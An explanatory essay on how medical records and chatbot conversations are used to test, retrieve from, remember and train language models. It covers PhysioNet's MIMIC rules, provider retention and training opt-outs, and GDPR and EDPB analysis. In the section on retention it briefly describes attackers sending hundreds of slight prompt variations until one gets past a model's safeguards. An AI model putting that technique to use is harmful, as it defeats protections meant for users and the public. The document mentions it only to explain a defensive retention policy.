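PhysioNet, an archive run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shares medical data with researchers. Its best-known collection, MIMIC, holds records of patients treated at a Boston hospital, including doctors' notes and chest X-rays. Ethics boards waived the requirement for patients' individual consent because the project did not change anyone's care and its staff had removed names and other identifying details.

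Researchers who use MIMIC make promises in place of the patients' missing consent. The dataset's instructions require them to take a course in research on human subjects and sign a data-use agreement. PhysioNet's licence allows them to use the records only for scientific research and forbids them to share access with anyone else.

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a language model can predict from 1,000 discharge notes which patients will return to hospital within a month. A script puts each note into a prompt with the question. If the model runs on a company's servers, the script sends every note to the company through its API, the connection that lets one program use another. The company's software returns an answer and normally stores both the note and the answer. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs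 within 30 days by default, but may keep them longer to enforce its usage rules. A filter that looks for misuse could flag a note about a deliberate overdose, and a member of staff might then read it.

The researcher ends up with one accuracy figure. The model's weights have not changed, but another company has had 1,000 patients' notes.

PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) says that the agreement prohibits sending the data to third parties through APIs. It strongly recommends running models locally, and tells anyone who uses a cloud service to make sure the service does not keep the data, train on it or let anyone review it. The ban seems to conflict with these conditions for cloud use, unless a company that stores and reads nothing counts as a rented computer rather than a recipient of the data.

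| Where the model runs | What happens to the notes |
|---|---|
| The researcher's own computers | They stay there |
| A company's servers, with zero retention and no human review | The company processes them and keeps no copy |
| A company's servers, on Anthropic's default API terms | The company stores them for up to 30 days, or longer to enforce its rules |
| A company's servers, with data sharing turned on | The company may use them in its own tests and training |

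The last row describes an option that lets OpenAI's business customers share their evaluation data to help the company measure and train models. A customer can turn sharing on for a single project or a whole organisation. If a laboratory's administrator had turned it on for the whole organisation, a colleague's test on MIMIC could pass patients' notes to OpenAI for training.

PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) suggested particular services from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. In its 2025 notice, PhysioNet endorses none of them and warns that even a service that promises zero retention may keep traces through logging or caching. It tells researchers not to use a service whose practices they cannot fully verify. Few researchers can inspect a cloud company's caches, so under a strict reading most could use only local models.

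Anthropic has since limited zero retention. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, since 9 June 2026 it has kept all prompts to and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days. The rule applies to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on every platform that offers them, including for customers who otherwise have zero retention. Anthropic says it does this because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets past the safeguards. By default its staff cannot read the stored text, and a tamper-proof log records every access.

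These protections are useful, but PhysioNet does not allow a company to store the data at all, so a researcher who follows its rule cannot test these models on MIMIC. Published results on real hospital records may increasingly come from weaker models, so they may not show what the strongest ones can do.

Retrieval creates the same problem. A hospital might keep its index of notes on its own computers but use a hosted model to write the answers. The hospital then sends the retrieved notes to the company that runs the model each time someone asks a question.

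Researchers may also train on MIMIC, but PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tell them to treat any resulting model as containing sensitive information and, if they share it, to do so on PhysioNet under the same agreement as the original records. The model is therefore subject to much the same restrictions as the records, whereas researchers can publish a test's accuracy figure directly in a journal article.

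### What a chatbot's user can refuse

Suppose a man pastes his bank statement into a chatbot and asks for help writing to his landlord about late rent. The company has to process the statement to write the letter. It might also save facts about him for later chats, check the quality of the reply and train its next model on the conversation.

He cannot refuse the first use and still get the letter, and his chat is stored even in a mode meant to leave no history. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* gives a 72-hour retention period for temporary chats, and OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary ChatGPT conversation for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

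Memory works much like retrieval. The software saves facts from earlier chats and uses them in later answers, without changing the weights. Google lets users view, edit and delete what Gemini has saved, or turn memory off. In a temporary chat, ChatGPT creates no new memories, but it can use existing ones unless the user turns that off at the start.

None of the three large providers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, describes a separate setting for evaluation. Google's human reviewers judge whether Gemini's replies were inaccurate, harmful or of low quality, and they also write better replies, which Google uses to improve its models. One setting, Keep activity, controls both this review and training, so users cannot let Google evaluate Gemini on their chats without also letting it train on them. Switching the setting off also disconnects Gemini from some other apps, including their Google Workspace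 email and files, so users who refuse training lose features unrelated to it.

The providers also differ on what a refusal covers and how long they keep the chats:

| | Gemini | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats covered by a refusal to train | Future ones | New ones | New and earlier ones |
| Usual storage | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep activity off | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 5 years in training data if the user allows training |
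| Chats kept despite deletion | Those that reviewers have read, for up to 3 years | Those separated from the account, or needed for security or legal reasons | Those flagged for breaking the rules, for up to 2 years |
| If the user sends feedback | Google may use the last 24 hours of chats | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation | Anthropic keeps the related data for 5 years |

The last row is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that feedback can send an entire conversation to training even if the user has opted out. If the man clicks thumbs-down because the letter sounded rude, OpenAI may also train on his bank statement.

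### Anthropic's change of terms

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed training on conversations only if the user had opted in or reported the material, or if the company's systems had flagged it for a safety review. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, Anthropic told existing users that to keep using Claude they had to choose by 8 October whether to allow training. Those who agreed also accepted storage for five years instead of 30 days. The change did not apply to business customers.

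*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change to Claude.ai's terms as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms allow training unless the user disables it. Anthropic describes the change as giving users a choice. It did ask every user, and the new terms covered only new or resumed chats. But some people will accept a notice without reading it, so asking users to switch training off leaves more of them enrolled than asking them to switch it on.

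According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company has kept the training choice since then. In January 2026 it added a separate policy on health data for users in some US states who connect health apps to Claude. A larger revision in July covered connected apps, age and identity checks, and people who take part in Anthropic's research. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* reports that the policy now lets Anthropic train models on participants' answers to studies and interviews. Switching off training for chats may not cover those interviews.

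### Purpose and legal basis in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to have a legal basis for each purpose for which it uses personal data. For Gemini, Google says it relies on its contract with the user when answering questions, on "legitimate interests" when improving its services and training models, and on consent for Memory and for training on voice and video recordings.

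The user's options depend on the legal basis for using his data. If the basis is consent, he can withdraw it at any time. If it is legitimate interests, he can object, and the company must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue. If it is the contract, his main option is to stop using the service.

Google asks for permission before training on a recording, but trains on typed chats until the user objects. This difference does not depend on how private the content is, since a typed account of a man's debts reveals more than a recording of him asking about the weather.

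Under the GDPR's purpose limitation principle, a company that wants to reuse data without relying on consent must consider how closely the new purpose relates to the original one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences and the safeguards. The GDPR treats scientific research, with proper safeguards, as compatible with the original purpose. A hospital therefore has a much stronger case for studying its own records to improve treatment than for training a commercial chatbot on them.

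The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data-protection regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) divides a model's life into development, which covers everything before the model is put to use, and deployment, which covers everything after. Training belongs to development, while retrieval and memory belong to deployment. Evaluation has no category of its own, so a test before release falls under development and a check of live conversations under deployment. The opinion does not analyse whether training is compatible with an earlier purpose.

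A regulator decides case by case whether development and deployment have separate purposes. The EDPB expects companies to give some detail even at an early stage, such as the type of model, what it should be able to do and whether they plan to sell it.

To rely on legitimate interests, a company must pass a three-part test. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The use must be necessary, meaning no less intrusive method would work as well. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

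A company that wants to help tenants write better letters would have little trouble with the first part of the test. For evaluation, the difficult part is necessity. If the company could use invented bank statements to test equally well whether the model misreads a balance, it does not need the man's real one. If real statements are messier in ways that matter, a small sample may be enough. Training uses many more conversations, so the company has more to justify. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, which should do little harm to training here because a model can learn to write such a letter without learning who owed the rent.

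The balance of interests depends heavily on what people reasonably expect. The EDPB asks whether a use affects only the user's own service or changes the service for every customer. The man may well expect the chatbot to remember his landlord's name next week. He is less likely to expect his statement to help shape a model that everyone uses, and a sentence in the privacy policy is not enough to change that. The landlord, whose name and address are in the letter, has not agreed to any use of them. Google relies on legitimate interests when it processes data about other people to carry out a user's request.

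The GDPR bans the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In a 2023 judgment against Meta, cited by the EDPB, the CJEU held that if sensitive and ordinary data are collected together and cannot be separated, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the same ban. Any large collection of chat logs contains details about users' health, so legitimate interests alone look like a weak basis for training on it. The AI Act's permission to use sensitive data covers only finding and correcting bias, so it does not provide an exception for training in general.

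The opinion dates from December 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The proposed text kept the balancing test but gave people an unconditional right to object, whereas the existing right requires them to give reasons related to their own situation.

### Withdrawing data

A person who changes his or her mind asks very different things of a test file, an index and a set of weights.

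Suppose a hospital has tested a model on 1,000 records, the model got 812 right, and one patient withdraws consent. The hospital deletes that patient's record and can recalculate the score without running the model again. The score changes from 81.2% to 81.18% if the model got that record right, or to 81.28% if it got it wrong. If another company hosts the model, the hospital must also make sure that the company has deleted its copy of the record.

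To remove data from an index, the operator deletes the passage and its vector. This may take time, because a system can hold several copies. Google warns that after a user deletes an email Gemini has access to, Gemini's answers may not reflect the deletion for days. Saved conversations that quoted the email are separate copies, which the user also has to delete.

A trained model's weights contain no individual record that can be deleted. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, switching training off doesn't affect models that the company has already trained or training runs already under way. Only retraining without that person's data would remove its influence exactly.

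The law still applies to those weights unless the model is anonymous. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of obtaining the personal data of anyone in the training set is insignificant, whether by extracting it from the weights or by questioning the model. It expects regulators to check such claims thoroughly, for instance by looking at how the company tested the model against known attacks. PhysioNet goes further and treats every model derived from MIMIC as sensitive, so it doesn't have to judge each one.

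If a company broke the law in training, regulators can fine it, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the unlawful part of its dataset. If the company can't erase only that part, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if that would be proportionate. They may consider whether the company could fix the violation by retraining. An order to destroy a large model over one person's chats would be hard to justify, but it would be more plausible if the company had unlawfully trained on the records of millions of people.

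A hospital that deploys someone else's model must also make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. But the EDPB considers that unlawful training should not affect a model's later use if the model is truly anonymous. This gives developers a good reason to prevent memorisation. It also means that people whose data a developer took unlawfully may be unable to stop the use of the resulting model, although regulators can still punish the developer for the training.

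The EDPB's most practical suggestions apply before training starts. A company can wait a reasonable time between collecting data and using it, and can let people opt out without giving reasons. If it collects chats in March and trains in June, it only has to delete a person's chats if they object in April, but it may have to train a new model if they object in July. The EDPB also suggests letting people report answers that reveal their data, so that the company can reproduce the problem and try to fix it.

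A privacy measure can prevent users from withdrawing their data even when it is still in a file. Google disconnects a reviewed chat from the user's account before sending it to outside reviewers. This protects the user's identity, but it also means that deleting their activity does not delete the chat. Anthropic also stores training data in de-identified form, yet it promises not to train future models on a chat that the user has deleted, which suggests that it can still match the stored copy to the deleted chat.

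A court order can also override a deletion policy, as in 2025, when the court hearing the New York Times's suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI told users that the order did not change its training policies, but a promise to delete chats within 30 days always has an exception for legal requirements. OpenAI's expert later searched for newspaper text in 20 million conversations that users had written for unrelated reasons.

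### Old consent and new brain models

Research data can outlast the purpose for which people gave it. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) examines general-purpose models trained on recordings and scans of brain activity. A developer hides a short stretch of a recording and trains the model to predict it from what comes before and after. This requires no labels such as "seizure", so developers can combine clinical datasets collected decades ago with data from consumer devices. They can then adapt the model to a new task with very few examples. One model, BrainWave, needed five to detect early-stage Alzheimer's disease.

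If a woman with epilepsy let researchers record her brain activity in 2005 for a seizure study, testing a new seizure detector on that recording is close to what she agreed to. The detector keeps its settings during the test, and researchers need to share only the detector's error rate outside the laboratory.

Pretraining a general brain model on the recording is much further from what she originally agreed to, because the developer may not yet know what the model will be used for. It might help neurologists in intensive care, a use the startup Piramidal is piloting with the Cleveland Clinic. It might also be used in a sleep-tracking headband, a product for which Muse already uses such models. A consent form from 2005 could hardly have mentioned either use.

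In retrieval, a clinic's software could find old recordings that resemble a new patient's and show them to the doctor. The purpose is medical, much like the original one, but this would show the woman's recording to a stranger, which neither testing nor training requires.

Asking everyone for consent again would be the most respectful solution, but many participants will have moved or died. Losing their data would harm people with rare diseases. Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease affects about one person in a million each year, so researchers would struggle to collect enough labelled recordings to train a model for that disease alone. A general model trained on everyone's data might need only a few recordings from people with the disease.

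Hanley and colleagues suggest shifting the debate from ownership and copyright, which dominate arguments about text, to stewardship, dignity and collective governance. Under stewardship, an archive or committee would judge new uses on behalf of the people in the data. PhysioNet's agreement is a modest example. If the woman's recording were under the same terms, a university could pretrain a brain model on it for research and share the model with other approved researchers, but a headband maker could not build the model into a product. She would still have no say unless the archive gave participants a place on the committee.
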